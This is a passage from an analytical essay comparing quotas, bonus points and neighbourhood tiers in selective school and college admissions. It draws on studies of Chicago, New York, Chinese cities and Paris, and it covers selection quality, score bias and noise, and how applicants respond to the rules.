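Computer scientists often report a different measure of quality, nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain). It divides each person's value by the logarithm of one more than their rank, so that the top positions count most, and adds up the results. This sum is then divided by the same sum for the original ranking, so a score of 1 means no change. Gale and Marian report an nDCG of 0.957 for their New York bonuses when schools select 5% of pupils.

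The measure reflects how far the new list departs from the old one, so the result does not mean that the selected pupils are 4.3% worse. Gale and Marian had no data on how the pupils later performed. The measure also counts changes in order that don't affect who is admitted. If the school with twelve applicants gives group A a 15-point bonus, it admits three A applicants, and the mean score falls by 2%. With raw scores as the values, the new list has an nDCG of 0.967. Listing the same six people by raw score would raise the nDCG to 0.986, so more than half of the apparent loss comes from their order.

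If the original scores were biased, a bonus that corrected them would lower nDCG but improve the selection.

### Chicago's neighbourhood tiers

A school that wants to help one group but selects by another characteristic also lowers the quality of its intake more than it needs to. Chicago used racial quotas at its selective high schools until 2009, then replaced them with the neighbourhood tiers described earlier. Ellison and Pathak (2021), in *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action*, estimated how much the tiers lowered the quality of the intake at the two most selective schools, Payton and Northside. They reran the 2013–14 admissions once by score alone and once with bonuses for race and low income just large enough to match the make-up of the intake under the tiers. "Minority" here means Black and Hispanic students, and "low-income" means those entitled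 to free or cheaper school lunches. The scores are on a 100-point scale, not the 900-point scale used earlier.

| School and rule | Minority | Low-income | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payton, score alone | 21.4% | 15.0% | 99.1 | 97.1 |
| Payton, bonuses | 36.8% | 24.5% | 98.8 | 94.6 |
| Payton, tiers | 36.8% | 24.5% | 98.0 | 89.0 |
| Northside, score alone | 18.9% | 22.8% | 99.0 | 97.0 |
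| Northside, bonuses | 35.5% | 34.0% | 98.7 | 94.2 |
| Northside, tiers | 35.5% | 34.0% | 97.7 | 87.3 |

At Payton, the bonuses lower the mean score by 0.3 points and the tiers lower it by 1.1, so about three-quarters of the drop under the tiers adds no minority or low-income students. This extra drop comes from selecting by neighbourhood, not from reserving seats, since a quota for each combination of race and income could admit the same students as the bonuses.

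The tiers lower the quality of the students admitted more than the bonuses do because they sort people inaccurately. Under the tiers, the schools admit some white and Asian students from poor neighbourhoods with scores around 94, who add nothing to either share, and turn away high-scoring minority students who live in better-off areas. To reach the same minority share, the schools must then go much further down the list in the poorest tier. This widens the gap between the average scores of minority students and others from 1.8 points at both schools with the bonuses to 3.2 at Payton and 3.8 at Northside with the tiers.

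The loss can also be measured in places for minority and low-income students, with the mean score held fixed. Bonuses of 2.6 points for minority students and 5 for low-income students could have given Payton the same mean score as the tiers did, 98.0, with an intake that was 48% minority and 40% low-income.

Ellison and Pathak prefer to measure cost by the spread of scores within a school, because a school can fit its teaching more closely to students who are at a similar level. They define a plan's efficiency as:

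(spread with bonuses − spread by score alone) ÷ (spread under the plan − spread by score alone)

When the comparison matches only the minority share at Payton, the standard deviation of scores is 0.80 with selection by score alone, 1.29 with a bonus for race and 2.71 under the tiers. The bonus therefore raises the standard deviation by 0.49 and the tiers raise it by 1.91, which makes the tiers 26% efficient (0.49 ÷ 1.91). When the comparison matches both shares, the tiers are 28% efficient at Payton and 22% efficient at Northside.

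The tiers do even worse at finding low-income students, with an efficiency of 17% at Payton. For any given low-income share, a policy based purely on race would have produced a smaller spread than the tiers. Ellison and Pathak explain that a student with a very high score from a very poor neighbourhood is unusual for that neighbourhood, and may well not be poor. Race also becomes a weaker sign of poverty among top scorers, but it weakens less than neighbourhood does.

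Chicago could improve its plan by choosing better neighbourhood measures, using the full index instead of four tiers, and considering whether each student qualifies for free lunches. These changes would raise efficiency to 44% at Payton and 39% at Northside. More complex formulas, built with machine learning, did only slightly better.

Chicago's actual switch from quotas to tiers affected the two schools differently. At Payton, 28% of the students admitted would have been Black under the old quotas, compared with 15% under the tiers, with a mean score of 98.0 under both. At Northside, the tiers brought in more minority and low-income students than the old quotas would have, and the mean score was about 1.2 points lower.

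A difference of a point or two near the top of this scale goes with a large difference in later results. Ellison and Pathak looked at Advanced Placement exams, college-level tests that American pupils take at school, and gave one point for the lowest pass mark, two for the next and three for the highest. Students who entered with a score of 98 earned about 8 of these points in total, those with 99 about 11, and those with the highest scores about 14. But students with lower scores often attended schools with fewer advanced courses, so these figures overstate how badly they would have done at Payton.

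The comparison also counts only the admission of minority and low-income students as a benefit of the tiers. A city might want to help children from poor neighbourhoods for other reasons, such as nearby violence or weak local schools, which individual records do not show. Ellison and Pathak acknowledge this, but they doubt that the students who gain from the tiers are the disadvantaged ones.

### When scores understate ability

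All these losses in quality depend on the scores being accurate. Suppose instead that group A's scores in the original example understate ability by 5 points. Then the A applicants who scored 86, 79, 74 and 68 should have scored 91, 84, 79 and 73.

| Places for group A | Mean score | Mean true ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3 | 88.2 |
| 2 | 87.2 | 88.8 |
| 3 | 85.5 | 88.0 |
| 4 | 82.2 | 85.5 |

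The second A place now improves the selection, because the A applicant with a recorded score of 79 is really 4 points better than the B applicant with 80. A selector who looked only at recorded scores would count this improvement as a small loss. The third place lowers quality again, because it replaces a B applicant with 84 with an A applicant who is really at 79. A 5-point bonus corrects the scores exactly and gives group A two places.

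A proportional quota takes the same top fraction of each group. If ability is distributed the same way in both groups, this selects the most able people however large the bias is, as long as the bias doesn't change the order within each group. With a bonus, the selector has to know the size of the bias to set the right amount. But if the groups also differ in ability, a proportional quota overcorrects.

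A quota that guarantees only one place is less reliable. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, study the Rooney Rule, under which American football teams must interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. In their model, a committee chooses a few finalists from a large pool. Ability has the same distribution in both groups, with a few people far ahead of the rest, but the committee divides each minority candidate's value by a factor β greater than 1. If it has chosen no minority finalist, it must replace its lowest-ranked finalist with the best minority candidate.

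Whether the replacement is really better depends on the size of the bias, the relative size of the minority group, how far the best people stand out and the number of finalists. Kleinberg and Raghavan derive the exact condition. Suppose there are two finalists, and the chance that a candidate's ability exceeds *t* is 1/*t*². Their formula then gives these results:

| Minority applicants per 100 majority applicants | Bias at which the rule starts to raise expected quality |
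|---|---|
| 100 | β of about 1.85 |
| 50 | β of about 2.9 |
| 25 or fewer | never |

The thresholds are high because the rule takes effect only when the committee has found no minority finalist. If the bias is mild, the lack of one usually means no minority candidate was outstanding. In the last row, even a committee that completely ignored minority candidates would not gain from the rule, because the best of 25 people is on average no better than the second best of 100. A rule that helps with a given number of finalists never does harm with a larger number. *Interventions for Ranking in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2020) extends the analysis from shortlists to full rankings.

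The selector may lose little from bias even when applicants lose a lot. Faenza, Gupta and Zhang (2020), in *Reducing the Feeder Effect in Public School Admissions*, model New York's schools as a single ranking that all students agree on, and assume that schools underestimate disadvantaged students' ability by a fifth. If ability follows a distribution like Kleinberg and Raghavan's, the average ability of the intake hardly changes at most schools, because each school admits some advantaged students who should have gone to a lower-ranked school but also some disadvantaged students who should have gone to a higher-ranked one. Yet one disadvantaged student who should have been placed about halfway down the ranking ends up 88% of the way down. If ability instead follows a bell curve, the quality of the intake falls noticeably at the top schools.

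Faenza and colleagues got the figure of a fifth by comparing SAT scores at New York schools with high and low economic need. This method treats almost the whole gap between the two groups of schools as error in the scores. The college-grade evidence described earlier gives little support for so large a correction.

### When scores are noisier for one group

Scores can be right on average for both groups and still be less precise for one of them. An admissions officer may know what a grade from a familiar school means but have to guess at one from an unfamiliar school. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, show that a single cut-off then favours the group with the less precise scores, as long as the selector admits fewer than half of the applicants, because overestimates push more of that group's members above a high cut-off.

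They prove that in their model equal selection rates always produce better selections than a single cut-off on raw scores. For example, suppose two groups of equal size have the same spread of ability. Errors in their scores have a standard deviation half as large as that of ability in one group and equally large in the other. A school that admits a tenth of all applicants would get these results, with ability measured in standard deviations above the average:

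| Rule | Admitted from the precise group | Admitted from the noisy group | Average ability of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cut-off on raw scores | 7.4% | 12.6% | 1.36 |
| Equal selection rates | 10% | 10% | 1.41 |
| Scores corrected for noise | 12.6% | 7.4% | 1.42 |

The last rule moves each score towards the average, and moves noisy scores further. It gives the best selection because a very high score is weaker evidence of quality when the measurement is noisy. So equal selection rates give a better selection than ignoring the difference in noise, but a slightly worse one than allowing for it. Emelianov and colleagues note that their result may not hold when the selector already takes group membership into account, or when scores are biased as well as noisy.

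This result supports a quota for a disadvantaged group only if the group's scores are more precise than other candidates' scores. If they are noisier, selection on raw scores already admits too many of the group's members, and equal admission rates would reduce its places. If a selector draws up a shortlist and then learns each candidate's true quality, equal rates on the shortlist help when it is only slightly longer than the number of places or very long, but can do some harm at lengths in between.

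*Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* looks at a school that does correct for noise. The school can add points if it knows that scores understate a group's ability, but it cannot recover information the scores never contained. Able applicants from unfamiliar schools therefore find it hard to stand out. Better information helps the school identify them more than a bonus would, which is one argument for keeping admission tests. A University of California task force found in 2020 that test scores predicted results better for under-represented groups than for others. But a required test keeps some people from applying. In simulations with data from the University of Texas at Austin, dropping the test improved both the academic quality and the diversity of the intake in some cases and worsened both in others.

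These models treat ability as fixed. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (2022) shows that if candidates choose how hard to work, equal selection rates can either raise or lower the quality of those selected.

### What later performance can reveal

The studies of college grades described earlier looked for bias by comparing students with equal scores. Noise complicates that test, as Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, explains. Let *u* be the number of points by which the scores understate group A's ability, and let λ (lambda) be the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences. Among applicants right at a common cut-off, A's average lead in true ability is:

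λ*u* + (1 − λ) × (A's average ability − B's average ability)

Suppose the scores have a reliability of 0.8. If the groups are equally able and the scores understate A's ability by 5 points, A applicants at the cut-off are 4 points better than B applicants. If the scores are unbiased but A's average ability is 5 points lower, A applicants at the cut-off are 1 point worse, because more of them got there through luck. If A's average ability is 5 points lower and the scores also understate it by 1.25 points, the two effects cancel, and students admitted at the cut-off perform equally well despite the bias.

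So a test that slightly overpredicts the grades of a lower-scoring group, as Marini and colleagues found for the SAT, could still be unbiased or even slightly biased against that group. But the overprediction is evidence against a large bias against the group.

Comparing the averages of all admitted A and B applicants is even less informative. If the school in the original example admits three A applicants, their mean score is 79.7 and the B applicants' is 91.3. This gap of 11.7 points is a poor measure of the policy's effect on quality, since the policy lowers the overall mean by only 1.8 points. Part of the gap would exist under any rule, because the best B applicants are far above the cut-off. To measure the effect, a researcher has to compare the people who gained places with the people who lost them, and the school never sees how the second group would have performed.

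A similar problem affects evidence from American law schools. Mathioudakis and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Linda Wightman of nearly 25,000 law students. Students of colour had much lower admission test scores than white students, but the difference in bar exam pass rates was too small to justify the large gap in admission rates. This suggests that strict selection by score would have excluded many people who went on to qualify, but it does not show that they did as well as the applicants they displaced would have.

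### The mismatch hypothesis

A policy might also harm the students it admits. According to the mismatch hypothesis, students who get into a selective school through affirmative action learn less there than they would have at a less demanding one, because the teaching is too advanced for them. Testing this requires comparing similar students at different schools. Poor grades at the selective school would not prove it, because the same students might have done no better elsewhere, and even a student near the bottom of a strong class may gain from being in it.

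In *Choice and Consequence*, Angrist, Pathak and Zárate (2019) compared applicants just above and just below the cut-offs at Chicago's selective high schools. These applicants are almost identical, except that those above a cut-off receive an offer. Because each tier has its own cut-off, the researchers could look separately at the students whom the policy helped. Attending a selective school did not improve these students' reading scores, and it lowered their maths scores.

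The hypothesis predicts this, but the results were similar for applicants who were unlikely to have benefited from affirmative action, and a poor match between student and school cannot explain their results. Angrist and colleagues traced the results to the schools that applicants attended if they missed the cut-off. Many went to the Noble Network, a group of charter schools (publicly funded but independently run) whose pupils did well in maths. A place at a selective school drew students away from these charter schools.

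This is good evidence that mismatch does not explain the lower maths scores in Chicago. It covers only students near the cut-offs and their test results at school, so it doesn't show what happens at universities or with much larger preferences. If students whom the tiers helped fared no worse than others, a wider spread of scores may also do less harm than Ellison and Pathak's measure of efficiency implies. That measure counts a wide spread as a loss on the grounds that students learn best from teaching at their own level.

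## What can applicants know in advance, and how do they respond?

The quality estimates so far treat applicants' scores as fixed. But applicants choose how hard to study, where to apply and sometimes whether to join a favoured group, and those choices depend on what they know about the admission rule. Before applying, they may want to learn the rule, estimate their chances and compare themselves with rivals. Afterwards, they may want to check that the school followed the rule.

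| Policy | Learn the rule beforehand | Estimate chances | Compare with others | Check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota for one group | Yes, if it includes the filling order | From the group's past cut-offs | By raw score, within each group | Yes, from the published cut-offs |
| Several overlapping quotas | Only with rules for counting people in two groups | Harder for people in two groups | By raw score, among people in the same groups | Often only from the full list |
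| Published bonus | Yes | From past cut-offs | By adjusted score, across all groups | Yes, from one cut-off |
| Adaptive priority | Yes, as a table | Only by also guessing one's rank in the group | Once ranks in the group are known | Yes, from the cut-off and the number admitted from the group |
| Unpublished adjustment | No | Roughly at best | No | No |

### The case for published points

Gale and Marian argue that schools should publish their bonuses before the application deadline. Each family can then add the points to its child's score, compare the total with past cut-offs and judge what the child needs to do to get in. After the decision, the school can show how many points came from grades, tests and each bonus. They accept that a quota is also simple to explain if it covers only one kind of disadvantage. They object mainly to using several quotas at once, because of the counting problem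 described earlier.

A bonus makes applicants easier to compare. If group A receives a 5-point bonus, an A applicant with 80 ranks ahead of a B applicant with 84, and both can work this out before the school has chosen anyone. Under a quota, they cannot tell which of them has the better chance without knowing each group's cut-off.

Predicting who will get in is harder, because knowing the bonus does not reveal the cut-off. Past cut-offs help, but they help under a quota too. For the twelve applicants in the earlier example, these are the lowest raw scores admitted from each group if the A applicants score 6 points lower or higher than expected:

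| Group A's scores | 5-point bonus: lowest A | 5-point bonus: lowest B | Reserve of two, filled first: lowest A | Reserve of two, filled first: lowest B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points lower | 80 | 80 | 73 | 84 |
| As expected | 79 | 84 | 79 | 84 |
| 6 points higher | 80 | 88 | 85 | 84 |

Here the cut-off for A applicants stays at about 80 under the bonus, while the cut-off for B applicants moves by 8 points. The reserve does the opposite. If B's scores changed by 6 points instead, A's cut-off would stay at 79 under the reserve but move between 74 and 86 under the bonus. So neither rule is more predictable in general. An A applicant who is sure of ranking in the group's top two is sure of a place under the reserve. The bonus is more useful to an A applicant who knows their score but not their rank in the group, provided that B's scores are fairly steady.

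Applicants also cannot tell from a published bonus why it is that size. Under the New York bonuses described earlier, a low-income pupil at a school where 80% of pupils are in need gets 10.6 points. Gale and Marian also calculated bonuses for schools that cannot predict how far down their lists they will go, and these give the same pupil 16.8 points. The family can check the arithmetic in either case, but it has to trust the city's statistics used to set the bonus values.

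A bonus visibly adjusts the score of every member of the group, including those who would have won a place without it, such as the A applicant with 86. Under a quota, authorities can also reveal which students hold reserved places. Hu and Zhang (2025) report in *Verifiable affirmative action in Chinese high school admissions* that Chinese officials customarily do so.

An adaptive priority, whose bonus shrinks as more of the group get in, is also easy to publish. Çelebi and Flynn suggest a table with a row for each group, a column for each number of members admitted and a bonus in each cell. Applicants can read the whole table beforehand but cannot look up their own bonus, because it depends on how many members of their group score higher.

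Applicants know least when a college does not disclose its adjustment. American colleges that considered race rarely said how much it counted, and the law penalized awarding explicit points for it. Researchers have had to infer the size of the preference from its results. *The Impact of Race-Blind and Test-Optional Admissions on Racial Diversity and Merit* (Sirolly, Ma and Kanoria, 2025) used applicants' profiles and colleges' decisions from 2012 to 2020.

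*Effort, Race Gaps and Affirmative Action* (Hickman, 2009) estimates the admissions boost for minority students (Black, Hispanic and Native American) without data on individual applications. It compares the colleges that minority students and others attended in 1996 with the SAT scores of each group. If the better scorers in each group go to the better colleges, the scores of minority students and others at the same college show which scores colleges treated as equal. The estimated boost was worth 62 SAT points on average, and 98 points for students among the top 5% of minority scorers.

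Hickman cites another study, of three elite universities, which estimated the boost at 230 points for Black applicants and 185 for Hispanic applicants. This estimate concerns applicants' chances at particular universities, while the earlier one concerns where students ended up. But applicants at the time had no official figure for the boost.

### Checking the result in China

In Chinese cities, 50% to 60% of middle school graduates get into high school, mainly through a standardized test. Most cities make the most sought-after high schools reserve at least half their places for pupils from particular middle schools, usually in proportion to each middle school's size. Pupils compete for these places only with their own schoolmates. When the policy began, many middle schools chose the recipients before the test, through opaque procedures that were open to corruption. All the major cities abandoned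 this method after widespread criticism.

Hu and Zhang list 35 major cities for 2023, of which 23 filled reserved and open places in two separate rounds. Pupils submit a list of schools for each round, and only those without a place after the first round enter the second. The city then publishes each school's cut-off for each round. To check the result, a pupil looks for the best school on their first list whose cut-off they reached. If there is none, they do the same with the second list.

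Admitting pupils in two rounds is easy to check, but it makes it hard for pupils to decide which schools to list. Suppose two high schools, Oak and Elm, each have one open place and one place reserved for pupils from North middle school. North's pupils score 90 and 85, South's pupils score 80 and 75, and all four prefer Oak. If the city fills the reserved places in the first round and everyone lists Oak first and Elm second, the pupil with 90 takes Oak's reserved place and the pupil with 85 takes Elm's. Oak's open place then goes to the pupil with 80 in the second round. The pupil with 85 could have won that place by leaving the first-round list blank, but this is risky for anyone who does not know what rivals will score or list.

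Limits on how many schools pupils can list make the choice harder still. Only 7 of the 23 cities let pupils name more than one school for reserved places. Shanghai allowed one in 2022 and two in 2023, compared with 15 for open places.

The other 12 cities fill all places in a single round. The most common version fills a school's open places first, then its reserved places, and then gives any unfilled reserved places to the highest scorers left. This can produce confusing results. Suppose Oak now has four places: two open, one reserved for North and one reserved for West. Three applicants from North score 95, 88 and 80, two from South score 92 and 85, and nobody from West applies.

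| Procedure | Open places | North's reserved place | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved places first | South 92, North 88, South 85 | North 95 | North 80 |
| Open, reserved, then leftovers | North 95, South 92, South 85 | North 88 | North 80 |
| Hu and Zhang's proposal | North 95, South 92, North 88 | North 80 | South 85 |

Under the common version (second row), the North pupil who scored 88 holds a reserved place, although a pupil with a lower score holds an open one. Pupils who see this tend to suspect a mistake or corruption. Shenzhen used this version until 2022, when it switched to two rounds. Hu and Zhang attribute such switches to a desire for results that pupils can check.

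They call a procedure verifiable if pupils can confirm both their school and their kind of place from their own scores and lists and the published cut-offs. The school must be the best one on the list that the pupil's score can reach. The kind of place must follow one of two rules throughout:

- Pupils who reach the reserved cut-off get a reserved place, and the rest of those admitted get an open one.
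- Pupils who reach the open cut-off get an open place, and the rest of those admitted get a reserved one.

Hu and Zhang prove that only two ways of selecting pupils meet this standard while also ensuring that pupils never gain by misstating their preferences and never end up at a school they consider unacceptable. Both use deferred acceptance. One fills reserved places first, as in the top row of the table. The other, which is new, starts by having all applicants compete for every place as an open one. Those who fail then claim their group's reserved places, which reduces the number of open places and may push someone else out. In the example, the four highest scorers initially hold all four places. The North pupil with 80 then claims North's reserved place, and the South pupil with 85 drops out.

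Hu and Zhang prefer the new procedure partly because, like the Indian rule described earlier, it leaves reserved places to lower scorers. It also minimizes the number of pupils labelled as holding reserved places, which they think could make the policy easier to defend. But a low number doesn't necessarily mean a small effect. In the example, one pupil holds a reserved place under every procedure, yet only the new procedure admits a pupil who scored 80 ahead of one who scored 85.

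Hu and Zhang assume that the published cut-offs are honest. If a city gave a place to an official's child with a score of 60 and left that child out when calculating the cut-off, every other pupil's check would still succeed. Hu and Zhang also assume, without testing it, that pupils find the two rules intuitive, and they accept that other procedures might qualify if cities disclosed more information.

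A flat bonus is simpler to check because each school has only one kind of place and a single cut-off for adjusted scores. Under deferred acceptance, pupils can confirm that they got into the school they ranked highest among those whose cut-offs their adjusted scores met.

### Competing within a group or against everyone

The rule also affects how much an applicant gains by studying. Under a quota, an A applicant who scores higher moves past other A applicants. Under a bonus, the applicant also moves past B applicants whose raw scores are higher by about the size of the bonus.

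For example, suppose a fifth of applicants belong to group A. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 in both groups, with an average of 500 in group A and 600 in group B. Everyone gets into some college, but colleges differ in quality, and a quota gives group A a fifth of the places at each level. The table shows how many percentile points an A applicant would move up the ranking of college places by scoring 10 points more, if nobody else's score changed:

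| Applicant's score | No policy | 50-point bonus | Quota |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 600 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| 700 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

With no policy, an A applicant who scores 400 has few rivals close enough to overtake. Both policies bring more rivals within reach, which gives weaker A applicants more reason to study. The strongest A applicants are ahead of most rivals under either policy, so they have less reason to study than they would with no policy. The quota has larger effects here only because it is the stronger policy. A 100-point bonus would close the whole gap between the groups and produce the same figures as the quota.

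Bodoh-Creed and Hickman (2018), in *College assignment as a large contest*, prove a more general version of this result. In their model, students compete for places at colleges of different quality, and admission preferences and quotas can produce the same study effort and the same college assignments.

Hickman describes a preference that matches a quota. It is a version of the within-group percentile ranking discussed earlier, and it gives each minority student the score of the non-minority student at the same percentile. This is not usually the same as a flat bonus. Colleges can announce the method beforehand, but nobody knows how many points it is worth until everyone has taken the test. The adjustment shrinks as the gap between the groups narrows, and it is zero when the groups score alike.

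### Estimates for American colleges

To compare policies in practice, Hickman fitted a contest model to data on 1,314 American colleges and about a million first-year students in 1996. In the model, students decide how hard to study, and they cannot recover the effort if they miss the college they wanted. Studying is harder for some students than others because of differences in home life, school quality and access to tutors. Hickman estimated the levels of difficulty that would explain students' actual SAT scores, then used them to predict scores under other policies.

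The table shows how scores are predicted to change from their levels under the preferences colleges used at the time. The quota reserves a proportional share of places for minority students at every level of college quality.

| Group and policy | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority students, no preference | +23.2% | −2.4% | −5.9% | −1.9% | +4.1% |
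| Minority students, quota | +65.8% | +28.4% | +13.2% | +3.7% | −1.8% |
| Others, no preference | +7.4% | +2.9% | +1.2% | +0.4% | +0.7% |
| Others, quota | −0.1% | +1.4% | +1.8% | +2.3% | +2.3% |

These percentages apply to the part of a score above 580, the score Hickman treats as zero achievement, so they look large for low scores. At the minority median, 13.2% is about 38 SAT points.

According to the model, the existing preferences raised the scores of minority students in the middle of the range and lowered those of the strongest and weakest. The strongest could get into the same colleges with lower scores. The weakest moved up without extra work, and to rise further they would have had to overtake rivals who found studying much easier. Hickman concludes that a quota would do better than either alternative on nearly every measure. Overall scores would be higher, the score gap narrower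 for most students, and the gap in college quality would disappear. The main drawback is that the score gap at the 90th percentile would be 16% wider than under the existing preferences.

But the comparison is between a moderate preference and a much stronger quota. Hickman estimates that ending preferences would reduce minority enrolment in the top quarter of colleges by 33%, while the quota would raise it by 53%. The percentile-matching preference would do exactly as well as the quota, so the results are not evidence that quotas are better in themselves. The model also assumes that all students rank colleges alike and that colleges act like a single admissions board.

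Higher scores are a benefit only if studying for them is useful. The working-paper version of *College assignment as a large contest* estimates that competing for places through study, with no racial preferences, costs the equivalent of $91,795 in lifetime earnings at present value, compared with an ideal assignment by a planner who knows everything about the students.

Krishna and Tarasov (2013), in *Affirmative Action*, treat effort in a contest as potentially wasteful. In their model, a test gives more weight to acquired ability than its value to society justifies. Disadvantaged applicants have to work harder to get in, so favouring them adds to the waste. But those who succeed have more natural ability than advantaged applicants who succeed, so favouring them also improves selection.

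Krishna and Tarasov conclude that better selection matters more where education is expensive and places are easy to get, as in the United States. They find that preferences do more harm than good where the state heavily subsidizes a small number of places, as in India. This conclusion leaves out other purposes of India's policy, such as making up for past injustice.

### How students have responded

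Evidence from real students is mixed. Krishna and Tarasov cite a 2005 study by Ferman and Assunção of two leading public universities in Rio de Janeiro. After these universities introduced a racial quota, test scores in the favoured group fell by 5.5%, widening the achievement gap by a quarter.

In *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024) found the opposite in Texas, one of three American states where a Supreme Court ruling allowed affirmative action to resume. Racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed, with most of the improvement among minority students in the top half of the score distribution. An earlier version, *Affirmative Action and Pre-College Human Capital*, also reports a narrower gap in SAT scores.

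Cotton, Hickman and Price ran a field experiment on how affirmative action affects study effort. They paid pupils according to how they ranked in a maths exam and tracked how much they practised on a website. Affirmative action raised average study effort and exam performance for most of the disadvantaged pupils it targeted.

The contest models allow for both kinds of response, since a preference can bring a better university within reach of some students and make other students' places safer. Pastine warns in *Preferential Treatment in College Admissions and Student Incentives* that a badly designed preference can widen the score gap without making the student body more diverse. The policies in Rio and Texas also differed in size and in the students they reached, so the contrast between them is poor evidence about quotas and bonuses as such.

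### Quotas and points in the laboratory

In a laboratory, researchers can change the rule and keep everything else the same. Balafoutas and Sutter (2012) did this with two-winner contests in *Affirmative Action Policies Promote Women and Do Not Harm Efficiency*. Women tend to avoid competition more than men do, so the researchers tested whether a policy would lead more women to compete and whether the winners would be any worse. The 360 participants did four rounds of an addition task.

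Balafoutas and Sutter compared a contest with no policy to four alternatives. Under the quota, at least one of the two winners had to be a woman. Two versions of preferential treatment added a fixed amount to each woman's result. The fourth alternative repeated the contest if no woman won. For example, if the best two men solved 12 and 11 problems and the best woman solved 10, the quota would give her the second prize. A bonus of one problem would bring her level with the second man, and a bonus of two would put her ahead of him.

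According to *Gender, Competition and the Efficiency of Policy Interventions* (2010), women entered the contest significantly more often under both the quota and the preferential treatment, and the winners were no worse. Rice (2012) suggests that if less competition attracts able women who would otherwise stay out, a woman who wins need not displace a better man, because he might have won only against the weaker field without those women.

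The participants then played a game in which they did best by coordinating. They knew who had won and under which policy, and could have acted against winners whom a policy had helped, but they did not, according to the University of Innsbruck's *Scientists show positive effects of affirmative action* (2012).

In other laboratory tournaments, with a range of tasks, such policies also encouraged women to compete without reducing the quality of the winners. This is good evidence that comparisons based on a fixed list of applicants can overstate how much a quota or bonus lowers the quality of those selected. It is weaker evidence about admissions, where preparation takes years and most people who want a place already apply. The experiments also do not show whether quotas or bonuses work better, because the experimenters did not set the bonuses to help the same number of women as the quota.

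### Qualifying for the policy

Applicants can also respond by trying to join the favoured group. Joining lowers the score they need by the gap between the two groups' cut-offs. Under a flat bonus, this gap stays the same however many people join, but under a quota, each strong newcomer tends to raise the group's cut-off, so the next one gains less.

The form of the policy can also determine who loses a place to a false claim. Suppose the B applicant with 80 in the original example passes as a member of group A. Under a reserve of two places filled first, this applicant takes a place from the A applicant with 79. Under an 8-point bonus, which would otherwise select the same six people as the reserve, this applicant has 88 points and takes a place from the B applicant with 84. Under a 3-point bonus, the A applicant with 79 would again lose the place. So false claims always hurt genuine members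 of the group when the reserve determines how many of them get in, but under a bonus they can hurt either group.

Families can change schools to qualify for a policy that favours certain schools. Hu and Zhang explain that Chinese cities try to prevent this by requiring pupils to spend all three years at a middle school before they can compete for its reserved places. A family can still choose a weak school from the start, but the child then has to spend three years there. Many cities also limit how far a school's reserved cut-off can fall below its open one, which caps the possible gain. Wuhan's limit was 30 points until the city dropped it in 2024.

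The bonuses that Gale and Marian calculated for New York would create a similar incentive if schools adopted them. A pupil who moved from a school with 20% of pupils in need to one with 80% would gain 7.2 points, while being from a low-income family would add only one point. If the bonus were based on family income, changing schools would not increase a pupil's score, but some families might understate their income. A sliding scale reduces this temptation near the threshold, because a small change in reported income brings only a fraction of the bonus.

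## What happened in places that used bonuses, quotas or both?

Paris offers the most direct comparison of any city because it has used a bonus, then quotas, then both together, with the same schools and a similar pool of pupils. The University of Campinas in Brazil also moved from bonus points to quotas. Programmes in Chinese cities, New York and Boston combine the two or fill their reserved places in an unusual order.

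### Paris from 2008 to 2020

Since 2008 Paris has assigned pupils to its public lycées (upper secondary schools) through a computerized procedure called Affelnet. Families rank lycées, each application earns points, and a version of the deferred acceptance algorithm assigns pupils to schools. Fack and Grenet describe the original scale in *Mixité sociale et scolaire dans les lycées parisiens*. Pupils got 600 points for applying within their own district (the city had four), up to 600 for their marks, and 300 if they held a means-tested grant. About 17% of pupils in the last year of middle school held this grant, and "low-income pupils" in the figures below refers to them.

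The bonus gave pupils close to absolute priority. It was nominally worth half of a perfect set of marks, but the way the city converted marks into points made it worth far more. The city rescaled each subject to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, added up the subjects, gave the best pupil 600 points and gave everyone else points in proportion. Suppose the best pupil scored 120 in every subject, two standard deviations above average. An average pupil then got 500 points, and a pupil two standard deviations below average got 400. With the 300-point bonus, that weak pupil had 700 points and ranked ahead of the best pupil in the city.

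Its effect at each lycée therefore depended mainly on how many low-income pupils applied there. In 2016 a great many applied to Turgot, a lycée in the city centre, and Le Monde (2021) reports that a record share of its new pupils, more than 80%, were low-income. This appears to be the school that Gale and Marian say had an 83% low-income intake. Claude Goasguen, a member of parliament, complained to the education minister that the policy had produced the opposite of social mixing. He wrote in *Question écrite n° 97847* (2016) that pupils averaging 14 out of 20 could not get in.

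Fack and Grenet report that social segregation between public lycées in Paris fell by more than a third between 2002 and 2012. They attribute almost all of the fall to the bonus, which was meant to reduce it. Segregation stayed fairly stable in the neighbouring education districts of Créteil and Versailles, so a general trend is an unlikely explanation.

The bonus could not reduce the segregation between general and vocational lycées or between public and private ones. Fack and Grenet estimate that the first division accounts for a third of the social segregation that arises when pupils enter a lycée, and the second for a sixth. A bonus also cannot help pupils get into schools they do not apply to. Fack and Grenet surveyed about 10,000 pupils in 2013 and found that preferences differed by social background and, above all, by marks.

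In 2017 the city replaced the bonus with quotas. Charousset and Grenet (2023) explain in *La réforme d'Affelnet-lycée à Paris* that the city based each lycée's quota on the share of low-income pupils in its public middle schools. The 14 most socially advantaged lycées had on average 5% low-income pupils in 2007 and 20% in 2020. That rise covers nine years of bonuses and four of quotas, and the figures do not separate the two periods.

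Families continued to complain under quotas, filing about 2,000 appeals in June 2020, compared with 600 to 800 in earlier years, according to Le Monde. Neither form had changed the sorting of pupils by marks, which was still four to five times as strong in Paris as in the rest of France.

### The 2021 reform

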